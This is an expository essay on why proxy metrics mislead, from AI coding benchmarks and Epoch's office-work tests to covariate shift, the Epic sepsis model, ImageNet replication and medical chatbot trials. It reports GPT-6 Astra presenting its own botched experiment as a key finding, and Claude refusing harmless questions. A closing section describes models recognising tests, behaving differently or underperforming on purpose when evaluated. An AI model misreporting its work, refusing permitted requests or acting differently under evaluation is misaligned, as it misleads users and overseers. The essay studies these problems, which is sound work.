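Maintainers rejected some changes because the code didn't fix the problem, which the tests should ideally have caught. They rejected others for breaking something else in the project or for poor quality, such as long-winded code that ignored the project's conventions. The benchmark doesn't measure quality. Many more of Claude Opus 4's changes passed the tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but most of the newly passing ones had poor code quality, and the share that maintainers accepted barely rose.

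METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what AI can do. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a change after review. Better instructions might also prevent many of the complaints about style. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally use. METR found some sign that the gap was growing, but the trend disappeared when it looked only at models that were the best available when they were released. All five models are now more than a year old. The study is good evidence that the tests omitted something important, but it doesn't reliably show how often maintainers would accept the work of current models.

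One response is to put the omitted features into the score. Cognition, which makes AI programming tools, built the FrontierCode benchmark to test whether a maintainer would merge a model's change. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than twenty open-source developers wrote tasks for the first version from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The grading covers correctness, the quality of the tests the model writes, style, the project's own standards, and whether the model changed only what it needed to. An updated version grades these using tests the model can't see and a list of criteria written by a maintainer, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

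Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026, which also grades changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent on it, the best result in its comparison. Models from 2025 had already scored well above that on the older tests-only benchmark. Criteria written in advance are a much closer proxy for a maintainer's decision than tests alone, but a model could satisfy all of them and still produce a change that a maintainer would reject for a reason nobody had thought to list.

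### Benchmark scores and office work

Combining many benchmarks into one number doesn't solve the problem if the benchmarks all leave out the same things. The research group Epoch AI publishes such a number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and has compared it with how well models do the group's own work.

In a first round in October, six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Somebody still had to find and fix the mistakes, so this doesn't mean that 65 percent of the work was done. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set the limit on their output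 so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A grader who checked only that the experiment had run and been written up would have given it full marks.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models in November, and none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on the index. A company choosing between them by the index would have missed a difference that mattered a great deal for this kind of work.

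Epoch's tasks come from one small research organisation, and a law firm might find a different gap or none. The October average also slightly understates what the models can do on these tasks, because Hong and colleagues dropped a chart-making task that Claude Fable 5.1 could usually complete in one try. The comparison is still valuable because few like it exist. Another is the Remote Labor Index, in which people compare an AI's work on real freelance projects with what a paid professional delivered. The best system completed 2.5 percent of projects to that standard when the index began, and Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. Models are improving quickly at real work too, but from a much lower level than most benchmark scores suggest.

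### Being right once and being right every time

Sometimes an evaluator grades each answer correctly but combines the grades in the wrong way. Most benchmarks report the share of questions that a model answers correctly on a single try. Suppose two models both score 90 percent on this measure. The first always fails the same tenth of the questions, and the second fails each question one time in ten, at random. If a business asks each question four times, the first model will be right all four times on 90 percent of the questions, but the second on only about 66 percent (0.9⁴).

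*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both quantities. Its benchmark has 544 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They are grouped into 136 families, each made up of one question and three slight variations of it. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times, and used the results to calculate the chance that a model would get a whole family right in 16 tries, four for each question.

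| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

*Selected results from Kelly and colleagues.*

Claude Opus 5.5 is less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try, but 29 points behind when all 16 tries have to be right. About 4 points of that gap come from Claude refusing to answer some harmless questions. The gap grows partly because 16 tries give a model 16 chances to fail. It also depends on how the errors cluster, which single-try accuracy doesn't measure. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fell at random, its single-try accuracy of 97.8 percent would shrink to about 70 percent over 16 tries. It did far better because it tends to fail the same few questions repeatedly. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came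 from questions that a model failed every time, and half from questions that it got right on only some tries.

Single-try accuracy is a reasonable guide for someone who reads every answer before acting on it, because they can tolerate occasional errors. A company that runs a model unattended thousands of times a day needs the figures in the second column.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a group of earlier models had answered incorrectly, so neither column shows how often models fail on simple questions in general. The questions weren't trivial for people either. Individual people working without tools were right 91 percent of the time on the original question in each family, which is lower than the best models' score on a single try.

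### Whether a benchmark measures what its name promises

Psychologists have worried about similar problems for much longer, because nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly. They ask about a test's *construct validity*, the degree to which it measures what it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies the idea to language models, explaining that a model that does well on a valid test of intelligence is in some sense intelligent, while a high score on an invalid test may be irrelevant or misleading.

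For that study, Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. They found recurring weaknesses in how benchmark designers chose the property to measure, the tasks and the scoring rule, and concluded that these weaknesses undermine many of the resulting claims. The cases above show similar problems. SWE-bench Verified used realistic tasks, but its scoring rule left out code quality. Single-try accuracy measures something clear, but often not what the reader wants to know. The review examined the design of the benchmarks and did not compare scores with outcomes, so it can't show how far wrong any particular score is. It does suggest that cases like METR's are not rare.

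*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts two statistical checks from psychology and applies them to 56 benchmarks. *Convergent validity* means that tests of the same property agree with one another, and *discriminant validity* means that tests of different properties don't agree too closely. If a test of reasoning ranks models exactly as a test of memory does, it probably isn't measuring reasoning in particular. These checks need only scores, which makes them easy to run but unable to detect an omission that all the tests share. For example, ten programming benchmarks that only check whether code passes its tests may agree perfectly without measuring whether the code is readable.

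When a model passes a benchmark and sceptics reply that the benchmark never measured real intelligence, their opponents often accuse them of moving the goalposts. Neth defends the sceptics, arguing that it is reasonable to replace a proxy after discovering what it leaves out. Neth is right when the sceptic can name the missing feature and propose a way to measure it, as METR's reviewers could. A sceptic who can do neither hasn't given a reason to distrust the score.

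### Correcting a proxy with an audit sample

If a better label is already in the records, switching to it is usually the easiest remedy, as it was for the hospital software. Otherwise someone has to measure the outcome, though rarely for every case. They can measure it on a small random sample, called an *audit sample*, and use the results to correct the proxy for all the other cases. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) worked out the statistics for this method and called it *prediction-powered inference*.

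Here is an example with invented numbers. A company wants to know what share of a chatbot's 10,000 answers are good.

1. A judge model grades all 10,000 answers and passes 80 percent.
2. The company picks 500 of the answers at random and has people grade them too. On these 500, the judge passes 78 percent and people pass 67 percent, so the judge is too generous by 11 percentage points.
3. The company subtracts this error from the judge's overall figure: 80 − 11 = 69 percent.

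In symbols, the estimate is the average of S over all the answers plus the average of Y − S over the audit sample.

The judge passed 78 percent of the 500 audited answers and 80 percent of all answers, which suggests that the audited answers happened to be slightly worse than the rest. The method corrects for this, while using the people's 67 percent alone would not. The method is also more precise if the judge is reasonably accurate. Suppose that, among the 500, the judge passed 65 answers that people failed and failed 10 that people passed. The 95 percent margin of error is then about 3.3 points, compared with 4.1 points for the people's grades alone. Without the judge, the company would need people to grade about 760 answers to get the same margin.

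That saving is useful but modest, and it depends on how often the judge agrees with people about individual answers. If the judge passed 78 percent of the sample without regard to quality, the corrected estimate would still be right on average, but its margin of error would grow to 5.5 points, larger than it would be without the judge. Later versions of the method avoid this by giving a poor judge less weight.

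The company also has to audit each chatbot it wants to compare. Applying the old version's 11-point correction to a new one assumes surrogacy, which means that answers with the same grade are equally good whichever version wrote them. If the new version writes more confidently, that may raise the judge's grades more than it raises people's. The audit also depends on how well the graders measure the outcome. If they can't spot a wrong answer to a medical question, their 67 percent is too high as well.

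An audit also helps guide optimisation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in their model, an optimiser can avoid the damage if people keep changing which attributes the proxy counts and the optimiser holds the others constant. Neth replies that this requires people to measure every attribute, and if they could do that they wouldn't need a proxy. Neth instead suggests optimising the proxy while watching whether things are getting better or worse overall, and stopping when they get worse. This requires knowing only the direction of the outcome, which a regular audit can often supply. The audit won't supply it if the harm is slow to appear, or if something unrelated is pushing the outcome down at the same time.

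### Why more or newer proxy data does not help

Without an audit sample, the company would be in the same position as the shop that only counted clicks. If the judge graded a million answers instead of 10,000, the margin of error would fall from about 0.8 points to 0.08, but the figure would still be about 11 points too high. With the audit sample, the extra 990,000 grades would reduce the margin of error by less than a tenth of a point, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about how far the judge disagrees with people. The company should spend any extra money on more human grading.

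Newer data doesn't help, for much the same reason. The judge will overrate this month's answers as much as it did last month's. Last year's hospital bills record costs, just as older ones did, and a new set of programming problems graded only by running tests still won't measure readability.

### Outcomes that arrive too late

One objection to measuring the outcome in a small random sample is that people use proxies because they can't wait for the outcome. If a treatment is meant to prevent deaths in twenty years, counting those deaths takes twenty years however small the sample is.

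This limit is real, but it applies less often than people suggest. In most of the cases in this section, the outcome was expensive or awkward to measure rather than late. METR needed four maintainers willing to read code for pay. Epoch's staff graded the models' work by hand. Even in CAST, where the outcome was death, the drugs' harm was clear within a year, and doctors had already been prescribing such drugs for much longer. Whether measuring the right outcome is worthwhile depends on how much value is lost by optimising the proxy. Neth compares the value given up to make the measurement with the difference in value between the best achievable state and the one that the proxy leads to. In the example with happiness and beauty, this difference is 6.64 − 4.25, so it would be worth giving up as much as 2.39 points of value to find out what really matters and optimise that.

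When the outcome is decades away, an analyst can measure something between the proxy and the outcome, such as heart attacks instead of cholesterol or deaths. A surrogate index built on older, finished experiments can also help, though like any index it may leave out proxies that matter. It's also worth starting a small long-term sample now, because the results will come too late for the present decision but will help whoever faces a similar one in ten years.

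When a decision can't wait for any of this, the decision-maker can at least claim no more than the evidence shows and avoid optimizing the proxy to the extreme. Before CAST, a doctor could have truthfully told a patient that flecainide would suppress the extra heartbeats, but that nobody knew whether it would help the patient live longer.

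## Second cause: the metric was checked on the wrong population

A company can measure the right outcome and still draw the wrong conclusion if it measured that outcome on the wrong cases. The chatbot company's phone calls reached only its spring customers, and next year's customers may differ from them in two ways. They may bring a different mix of problems, while the chatbot handles each kind as well as before. The same score may also go with a different chance of success, even for the same kind of problem. The company can correct for a different mix by calculation, but not for a change in the chance of success that goes with a score.

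### A different mix of cases

Suppose a program transcribes 95 percent of phone calls correctly when the line is clear and 60 percent when it is noisy. The developer's test set is 90 percent clear calls and 10 percent noisy ones, so the program's accuracy on it is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5 percent. For a customer whose calls are half clear and half noisy, the accuracy is 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 60 = 77.5 percent. The program's accuracy on each type of call is the same in both cases, so the drop comes entirely from the customer's larger share of noisy calls.

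Machine-learning researchers call this *covariate shift*. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which the distribution of inputs differs between the two populations but the distribution of outcomes for any given input is the same.

The standard correction is *importance weighting*, which counts each tested case more or less heavily according to how common its kind is in the target population. The weight for a case of kind x is

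w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x),

where p is the share of cases of that kind. The estimate for the target population is the average of w(x) × Y over the tested cases.

In a test set of 1,000 calls, each clear call gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.556, and each noisy call gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The program got 855 clear calls and 60 noisy ones right. Its weighted accuracy is (855 × 0.556 + 60 × 5) / 1,000, or about 77.5 percent.

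The customer needs to know how many of its own calls are noisy, but it doesn't need to check any transcripts. *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (2022) makes the same general point that, under covariate shift, an analyst can work out the weights by comparing inputs alone. This makes the method attractive when outcomes are expensive to measure.

### What reweighting costs

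As with a surrogate index, the two populations have to overlap. If the test set had no noisy calls, computing their weight would mean dividing by zero, and no calculation could show how the program handles those calls. *Mandoline* (2021), which uses importance weighting to evaluate models, calls this problem *support shift*.

Thin overlap is nearly as bad. In the example, the 100 noisy calls have to represent half of the customer's traffic, so chance variation in those calls has a large effect on the answer. The 95 percent margin of error grows from 1.7 points for the original figure to about 4.9 points for the reweighted one, which the customer could match by checking about 280 randomly chosen calls of its own. If only 10 of the 1,000 test calls had been noisy, the margin would be about 15 points.

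One compromise is to raise every weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed this in 2000, in the paper that introduced covariate shift. Setting λ to 0 ignores the mismatch, and setting it to 1 corrects for all of it. With λ = 0.5, and the weights rescaled to average one, the estimate for the phone calls is about 86 percent. That estimate is steadier than the fully weighted one of 77.5 percent, but it is wrong by almost nine points. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) points out that the best λ depends on things the analyst doesn't know, such as how severe the shift is.

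Real cases also rarely fall into two groups. A customer's message can differ from the test messages in length, language, topic, mood and many combinations of these. The analyst has to estimate the ratio of the two distributions over all of them. *Mandoline* lists such high-dimensional data as a main difficulty. In practice, an analyst picks a few features that seem important and assumes the others don't matter.

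### The same score with a different meaning

Now suppose the customer's noisy lines are worse than the developer's, and the program gets only 40 percent of the calls on them right. The customer's true accuracy is 67.5 percent, but the reweighted estimate is still 77.5 percent because it uses only outcomes from the developer's calls. Testing more of those calls would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

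This is a failure of comparability. The essay-grading software described earlier has the same problem. X-ray grades for knee arthritis do too, if Black patients are in more pain than white patients with the same grade.

A change in the mix of cases can look like a change in what a score means if people don't record enough about each case. Suppose that 75 percent of billing chats that score 8 end in a solved problem, but only 25 percent of technical chats with that score do. In the spring, 90 percent of the chats that scored 8 were about billing, so a score of 8 meant a 70 percent chance of success. Next year half of them will be technical, and an 8 will mean a 50 percent chance. A company that recorded only the scores will see that fewer chats scoring 8 end in a solved problem. If it also recorded the topic of each chat, it can see that only the mix has changed and reweight its spring results.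 This is a good reason to record more about each case than seems necessary at the time. Reweighting by topic won't correct the estimate, however, if next year's technical problems are harder to solve at the same score.

A metric's meaning can also differ between populations because the outcome is rarer in one of them. Suppose an alarm goes off for 80 percent of patients with a dangerous infection and 10 percent of the rest. In a hospital where 100 of 1,000 patients have the infection, 170 alarms go off and 80 of them, or 47 percent, are correct. In a hospital where only 20 of 1,000 have it, 114 alarms go off and 16 of them, or 14 percent, are correct. The alarm detects infections equally well in both hospitals, but a doctor in the second should be much less worried by it. Analysts call this *label shift*, and they can correct for it too if they know how common the infection is and assume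 that the 80 and 10 percent rates carry over.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better when doctors treat it early. Epic, whose record-keeping software runs in many American hospitals, sells a model that predicts which patients will develop sepsis. The usual measure of such a model is the *AUC*, the chance that it assigns a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

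Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers reported an AUC of 0.63 on their own hospital's patients. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed about two thirds of the patients with sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs across several outside tests ranged from 0.47, which is slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

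Differences between patients explain only part of that range. Researchers define sepsis in several ways, so some of the tests also measured somewhat different outcomes. Some tests scored every prediction the model made, while others scored only the highest one for each patient. But whatever the reasons for the range, a hospital that had bought the model because of Epic's figures could still find that it performed worse than expected.

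The first version of the sepsis model used the same fixed formula at every hospital. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the second version, released in November 2022, which is trained on each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a study of 227,091 hospital stays in four large health systems, found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. That is much better than in the earlier tests, although it isn't a direct comparison. Results still varied a lot between institutions, and only a small share of alerts were correct. The study recommends that every hospital adopting the model validate it locally.

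### Rebuilt test sets and surviving rankings

Patients differ from one hospital to another. More surprisingly, image recognition researchers tried hard to reproduce the original population and still got very different scores.

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of labelled photographs that developers used throughout the 2010s to measure progress in image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for each. They drew on the same sources, gave the people who checked the images the same instructions, and for ImageNet used only photographs uploaded in a similar period. Existing models' accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images.

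The drops had three possible explanations. The first, chance, could not produce drops that large, since the new ImageNet test had 10,000 images and a margin of error of about one point. The second was that developers might have tuned their models to the old test images over the years. If so, the newest models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. But each additional point on the old test went with 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues concluded that the third explanation was probably right and the new images were slightly harder. They acknowledge that this evidence doesn't rule out tuning that contributed about equally to every model's drop.

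They also found that a small change in how images are chosen can make a test harder. To build ImageNet, online workers had looked at grids of candidate photographs and selected those that showed a given object. Recht and colleagues repeated this process, then used the same pool of photographs to make three test sets that differed in how many workers had selected each image.

| Images in the test set | Average share of workers who selected each image | Average change in accuracy |
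|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original test | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Selected by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Selected most often | 93% | +2.1 points |

*Changes are relative to the original ImageNet test, as measured by Recht and colleagues.*

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs of the right objects, and a developer could defend any of them as a fair test. Yet the choice of set changes accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the best and worst models from the several years after AlexNet, the 2012 model that began the field's rapid progress. A statement such as "this model recognises 83 percent of images" therefore means little unless the reader knows how the images were chosen.

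The rankings hardly changed. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9 to 72.2 percent but only from first place to third, and AlexNet fell from 56.5 to 44.0 percent and stayed 64th. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how this could happen. Each image has a difficulty and each model a single level of skill, s. If difficulty follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a model's accuracy is

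Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Making the images harder on average raises μ for every model at once, so all the scores fall and the order stays the same. The figures fit this well. A single shift of 0.34 inside the brackets predicts new scores of about 73 percent for the best model and 43 percent for AlexNet, each within about a point of the truth.

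The old test was therefore safe to use for picking the best model, but not for estimating how often that model would be wrong. In *Are We Learning Yet?*, a 2021 review of 107 surveys of machine-learning evaluation, Liao, Taori and colleagues call the second kind of question one of *external validity*, which is whether a result holds outside the test that produced it. They note that researchers had only recently begun to study it in depth.

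### Averages that hide failures

Rankings stay the same in the bell-curve model because each system has only one level of skill. Real systems can be good at different things. One may have learned to recognise a disease, and another to recognise the markings a particular hospital puts on its X-rays, which happen to go with the disease there. Researchers call this kind of association a *spurious correlation*. The second system may score higher at that hospital but do worse elsewhere.

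Many tests seemed to show that this rarely happens, because models that did better in the original setting usually did better in new ones too. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that averaging often produces this pattern. They trained 1,800 models to tell whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormality, using images from four collections, and tested them on 71,433 images from another hospital system. Across the models, accuracy in the two settings had a correlation of 0.86. But an algorithm that searched the new images for exceptions found a subset of 55,000 (77 percent) on which models that had been more accurate in the original setting tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.60.

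A new model can be more accurate than an old one overall but less accurate for most patients. In an invented example, one group makes up three quarters of the patients at a new hospital. The old model is right for 80 percent of that group and the new model for 78 percent. For the remaining quarter, the old model is right 50 percent of the time and the new one 80 percent. Overall, the new model is right 78.5 percent of the time and the old one 72.5 percent. Whether the hospital should switch depends on how serious the errors are in each group, and the overall averages don't show that tradeoff.

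An algorithm that searches for exceptions will find some by luck. To test for this, the researchers chose the subset using some of the models and measured the correlation on others. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and subsets made up of the hardest images had a correlation near zero. These checks make chance an unlikely explanation. The X-ray subset also had more patients with certain conditions of the lining around the lungs.

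The effect varied widely between datasets. About half of the examples showed a clear negative correlation in a collection of online comments that models had to classify as toxic or not, compared with only about 6 percent in a collection of drawings and photographs of everyday objects. Models trained on both pictures and text, with no specific training for these tasks, didn't show the effect. Salaudeen and colleagues caution that this isn't evidence of robustness, because such models may have seen the public datasets in training.

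Reports of the work have sometimes overstated the results. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, the project's senior researcher, as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". A negative correlation across many models means only that models with better average performance tend to do worse on the subset, so the best model on average isn't necessarily the worst there.

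A companion paper, *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argues that popular robustness tests don't include the kinds of change that make shortcuts fail, even though they are supposed to test for this. On this view, rankings survived earlier tests partly because researchers had chosen new populations that were too similar to the old ones for the shortcuts to fail.

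### Medical advice for real people

In these cases, the test and the target at least contained the same kind of data, such as photographs or X-rays, but chatbot tests often contain questions that no real user would write.

Bean and colleagues (2026) studied this in a trial with 1,298 members of the public and ten medical scenarios written by doctors. In one scenario, a young man gets a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as seeing a family doctor or going to hospital. Each participant was randomly assigned to use either one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) or whatever they would normally use, mostly a search engine.

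Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that when researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition 95 percent of the time and the right action 56 percent of the time. People using the same models identified a relevant condition less than 35 percent of the time and the right action about 44 percent of the time. People using a search engine identified a condition more than 40 percent of the time, so the chatbots seem to have made participants slightly worse at this task. The chatbots made no clear difference to participants' choice of action.

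The researchers also replaced the human participants with a language model that played the patient and talked to the chatbot. These simulated users identified a relevant condition roughly 60 percent of the time. That is closer than 95 percent to the rate with real people, but still nearly twice as high.

The models had been tested on complete, orderly descriptions, which people don't provide. According to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), participants often didn't know what to tell the model. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two people described symptoms of the same kind of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o. One said they had suddenly developed the worst headache ever, and the model correctly advised getting help at once. The other said they had a terrible headache, and the model suggested it was a migraine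 and advised resting in a dark room.

Researchers could not have predicted this by reweighting the original test, because it included no incomplete descriptions to give more weight to.

The gap also arose partly because participants sometimes ignored a correct suggestion and the models often mixed good advice with bad. The model's answer is only a proxy for the person's decision, so a test that grades answers would miss this part of the gap even if real patients had written every question.

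The participants were acting out scenarios, and someone with a real headache might describe it differently or try harder. The models also date from 2024. Today's much stronger models may be better at asking for missing information, so the figures are a poor guide to current chatbots, but the same method is still the right way to test them.

Simulated users have the same weakness in other fields. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative and more alike. They gave more information at the start and objected less when something went wrong, and many rated the service more favourably than people did. These differences can change how often the system under test succeeds. Basing simulated users on real conversations should reduce the gap. *SIM-UT*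 (2026), a test environment for chatbots that advise patients in Kenya, South Africa and India, did this and had local teams check the results. It still concludes that the chatbots need monitoring after release, because real conversations are longer and more varied than simulated ones.

### Who takes part in a study

Even a randomised experiment can describe the wrong population, since chance decides who gets the treatment but not who takes part.

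METR ran into this problem when it repeated an experiment on programmers. In the first half of 2025, it had asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do, then randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). In August 2025, METR began a second round, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks.

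METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For the new developers the figure was 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. It also warned readers not to rely on these figures, because of who and what had dropped out:

- Some developers declined to join or stay because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. These were probably the people who expected the most from it.
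- Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.
- Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI. One finished none of these tasks.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to say no. It thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason and the pay cut a smaller one.

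Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take the same time without AI. AI saves 5 percent of the time on 60 of them and 50 percent on the other 40, for an average saving of 23 percent. If the developer submits the first group but holds back half of the second, the average saving measured in a perfectly run experiment will be about 16 percent. If the developer holds back the entire second group, the measured saving will be 5 percent. Both results are correct for the tasks in the experiment.

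Unfinished tasks undo the balance that random assignment created between the two groups of tasks, so the result may be wrong even for the tasks that developers submitted. If developers mostly gave up on the slowest tasks when working without AI, that work would look faster than it is.

METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the benefit of AI to these developers. METR seems right about the direction of the error, but its size is hard to judge because reweighting would require knowing which tasks are missing and having enough similar ones in the data. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, uses assumptions chosen to favour AI and finds an overall saving of about 20 percent. It gives METR's own overall figure as 6 percent. The change from 19 percent slower to 18 percent faster among returning developers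 is also hard to interpret, because AI tools improved between the two rounds and the selection of tasks also changed.

Each of the alternative designs METR is considering has a drawback. METR could set the tasks itself, which would stop developers from holding any back, but they would no longer be doing their normal work. It could have each developer work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. Nobody would then avoid particular tasks, but more developers would refuse to take part, and the experiment would be less precise. It could also run shorter experiments with better pay, which would cost more but directly address developers' reluctance.

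### Tests that models recognise

Developers test AI models before release to find out how they will behave in use, including whether they deceive people or help with dangerous requests. This assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as elsewhere, which may not be true if it can recognise a test. It might behave better than usual, as a driver may slow down near a speed camera, or worse because it treats the situation as having no real consequences. It might also deliberately do badly on a test of a dangerous ability.

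In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They showed each model 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions such as whether the interaction came from an evaluation. The AUC, here the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best. The AUC of Google's models, for example, rose from 0.76 to 0.87. The study covered models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which newer ones have since replaced.

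Being able to recognise a test when asked is not the same as noticing one unprompted, and noticing is not the same as acting on it. Li and colleagues present their figures as an upper limit on what models would notice on their own. There is separate evidence on both further steps, which they summarise:

- In 2025, the safety organisation Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet brought up the possibility of a test in up to a third of its runs in some experiments on deceptive behaviour. Anthropic reported that such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 percent over the course of its training.
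- Several groups have found patterns of activity inside models that correspond to recognising a test. When researchers artificially strengthened or suppressed these patterns, the models' behaviour on safety tests changed.

The experiments that alter internal activity are the more important evidence because they suggest that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. A model's written comments about being tested are a weak measure of recognition, since it can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined distinguish internally between test prompts and prompts from real use, with an AUC above 0.7.

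This makes a good safety score weaker evidence when the model could easily recognise the test, but it doesn't show how much safer or less safe models are in use than in tests. Recognisable tests are also difficult to correct for statistically. If a model could perfectly tell tests from real use, the two would not overlap, and an evaluator could not reweight the test results to represent real use.

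To make tests more like real use, a group at OpenAI took real conversations, removed the last reply and had the model under test write a new one. This helps, but outside evaluators rarely have access to users' conversations. Li and colleagues found that every judging model rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use, even after the judging model rewrote up to nine of the final messages. A test that starts from another model's conversations may therefore still be recognisable as a test. Their own examples of real use came from public sources, which probably don't match any company's actual traffic, so their study has a smaller version of the problem it measures.

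### Sampling, subgroups and local checks

The most dependable remedy is to draw a random sample from the target population and measure the outcome on it. This works whether the mix or the meaning is different, because the result doesn't have to carry over from another population. About 385 cases are enough to estimate a percentage to within five points, however large the population is, but somebody has to measure the outcome in each of them. Like any other check, the audit sample described earlier gives a correction that is reliable only for the population the sample came from.

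Reporting results by subgroup takes the developer more work but saves work for everyone else. If the developer of the transcription program had published the figures of 95 and 60 percent, any customer could have weighted them by its own mix of calls. But each group needs a large enough sample, so reporting on ten groups at the same precision takes about 3,850 cases. Someone who looks at many small groups will also find a few that seem to do badly by chance. And a developer can report only on groups that somebody thought to record. The search method of Salaudeen and colleagues can find others, but it required training hundreds or thousands of models for each dataset, and the subsets it finds sometimes can't be described in words.

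A buyer can test the system on its own cases instead of relying on the developer's choice of groups, but this *local validation* can be slow. A hospital testing a sepsis model, for example, needs about 2,000 admissions to observe 100 cases if 5 percent of its patients develop sepsis. It should also hide the alerts from doctors at first. Otherwise doctors may treat some flagged patients before they become ill, and the model's correct warnings will look like false alarms. A small hospital may have to pool its data with other hospitals, which again means assuming that their patients resemble its own.

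If none of this is feasible, reweighting is still better than using the raw average, as long as the two populations overlap well and there is some reason to think that each kind of case behaves the same way in both. A few dozen outcomes from the target population are often enough to show whether that second condition is badly wrong. If the customer with the noisy phone lines had checked 50 of its noisy calls, it would probably have found about 20 correct transcripts instead of the 30 expected from the developer's figures.

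## Third cause: the relationship changes because the world does

Even a check on the right outcome in the right population applies only to the period it covered. If the chatbot company has changed its refund policy since the spring, the phone calls from then may no longer show what a score of 8 means, even though nobody has tried to raise the score.

### Which kinds of drift break a proxy

*Drift* is a change over time in the cases a metric meets or in the proxy–outcome relationship. To keep the numbers simple, suppose the company's scoring program only passes or fails each chat. In the spring, 500 of 1,000 chats ended in a solved problem. The program passed 80 percent of those and 20 percent of the rest, which makes 500 passes. A passed chat therefore had an 80 percent chance of being a success, and a failed chat 20 percent. Each month, the company applies these two percentages to the latest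 passes and fails to estimate how many problems it solved. Three things could change:

- *Input drift*: the mix of cases changes, but a pass or a fail still goes with the same chance of success. This is covariate shift over time.
- *Outcome drift*: successes become rarer or more common, but the program still passes 80 percent of them and 20 percent of the failures. This is label shift over time.
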